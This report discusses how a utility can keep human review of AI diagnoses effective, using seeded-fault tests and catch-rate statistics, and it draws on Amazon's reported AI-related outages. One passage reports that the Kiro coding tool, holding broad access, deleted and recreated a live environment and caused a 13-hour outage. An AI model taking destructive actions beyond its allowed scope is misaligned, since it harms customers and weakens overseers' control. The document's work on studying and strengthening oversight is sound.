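A reviewer who approves 99% of diagnoses may be working with excellent software or may have stopped checking. The table gives an invented example of each case, with figures per 1,000 diagnoses.

| | Good software, attentive reviewer | Poor software, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong diagnoses corrected | 4 | 5 |
| Right diagnoses overridden | 5 | 4 |
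| Agreement rate | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Wrong diagnoses that take effect | 1 | 45 |
| Seeded faults caught out of 20, on average | 16 | 2 |

The two reviewers have identical agreement rates, but a few seeded faults are enough to tell them apart. With five seeded faults, the attentive reviewer would catch at least three about 94% of the time, while the inattentive one would do so less than 1% of the time.

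The company seeds a fault by taking an old case whose cause a crew confirmed, attaching a plausible wrong diagnosis and putting it in the operator's queue at a quiet time. The system must block any resulting command and reveal the test as soon as the operator answers, so that no crew is sent out needlessly. Some replayed cases should have the right diagnosis, as in the simulator drills. Airport security similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags.

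Measuring the catch rate precisely takes more tests. If operators catch 12 of 20 seeded faults, the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to 50–70%. At six minutes each, 100 tests a year take only ten hours of operators' time, but that is too few tests to rank a dozen operators against one another.

Seeding faults probably also raises the catch rate it is meant to measure, because reviewers pay more attention when they meet errors more often. If one diagnosis in 100 is wrong and the company adds two seeded faults per 100, reviewers meet about three times as many errors as before. The extra attention is welcome, but the catch rate may fall again if the tests stop. At the second stage, the company should place the seeded faults among the referred cases and also give the software unfamiliar cases to see whether it refers them.

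### Restoring review at Amazon

Amazon added human checks after outages in late 2025 and early 2026, though it disputes much of the reporting about the outages. In December 2025, a tool that its cloud customers use to track costs failed for 13 hours. Engineers had let an AI coding tool called Kiro make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment, according to a Financial Times article that SoylentNews reproduced. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual action. It still introduced mandatory peer review for access to live production systems. The Stack noted that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer.

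The two explanations are compatible. Kiro could have made a bad choice that took effect only because someone had given it too much access.

In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, including one that stopped shoppers from checking out for about six hours. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune that it had no such requirement (Rogelberg, 2026, *Proceed with caution*). Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

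Internal documents suggest that Amazon tightened review more generally. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays reports that an early briefing listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, that someone deleted the reference before the meeting, and that a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day reset in which engineers needed two reviews for changes to 335 critical systems. This could be consistent with Amazon's denial if the rule covered every change to those systems, with or without AI help. The senior sign-off remains disputed, but Amazon has confirmed the peer review.

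A utility that restores review would do better to base it on what an action could damage than on whether AI proposed the action. In the wiki incident, a second approval would have caught the mistake only if the senior engineer had known that the page was out of date. Likewise, if leak-detection software relies on an old map of the mains, the utility should correct the map before it adds a reviewer.

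Restoring review also takes people. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October and January and denies that the cuts led to more outages. A gas company that moves its reviewers to other work after reaching the third stage may be unable to return to an earlier stage.

In June, Amazon security executive Eric Brandwine argued against relying on human approval at all. Brandwine said that people who repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (quoted in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). Brandwine prefers narrow permissions, automated safeguards and logs that show which agent acted on whose behalf, and would hold that person responsible for the result. Hembree points out that Amazon sells AI agents and would benefit if customers dropped manual approval.

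Narrow permissions would have helped in the December outage, and a utility should want them whether or not it keeps a reviewer. Holding someone responsible afterward is less useful on a gas main, because it doesn't stop a leak. Brandwine's claim about attention is plausible, but the quoted remarks include no measurements. A utility can test it by plotting the share of seeded faults each operator catches against the number of weeks they have been reviewing. If that share falls from 80% to 30%, requiring the same operators to approve more cases won't restore much protection.
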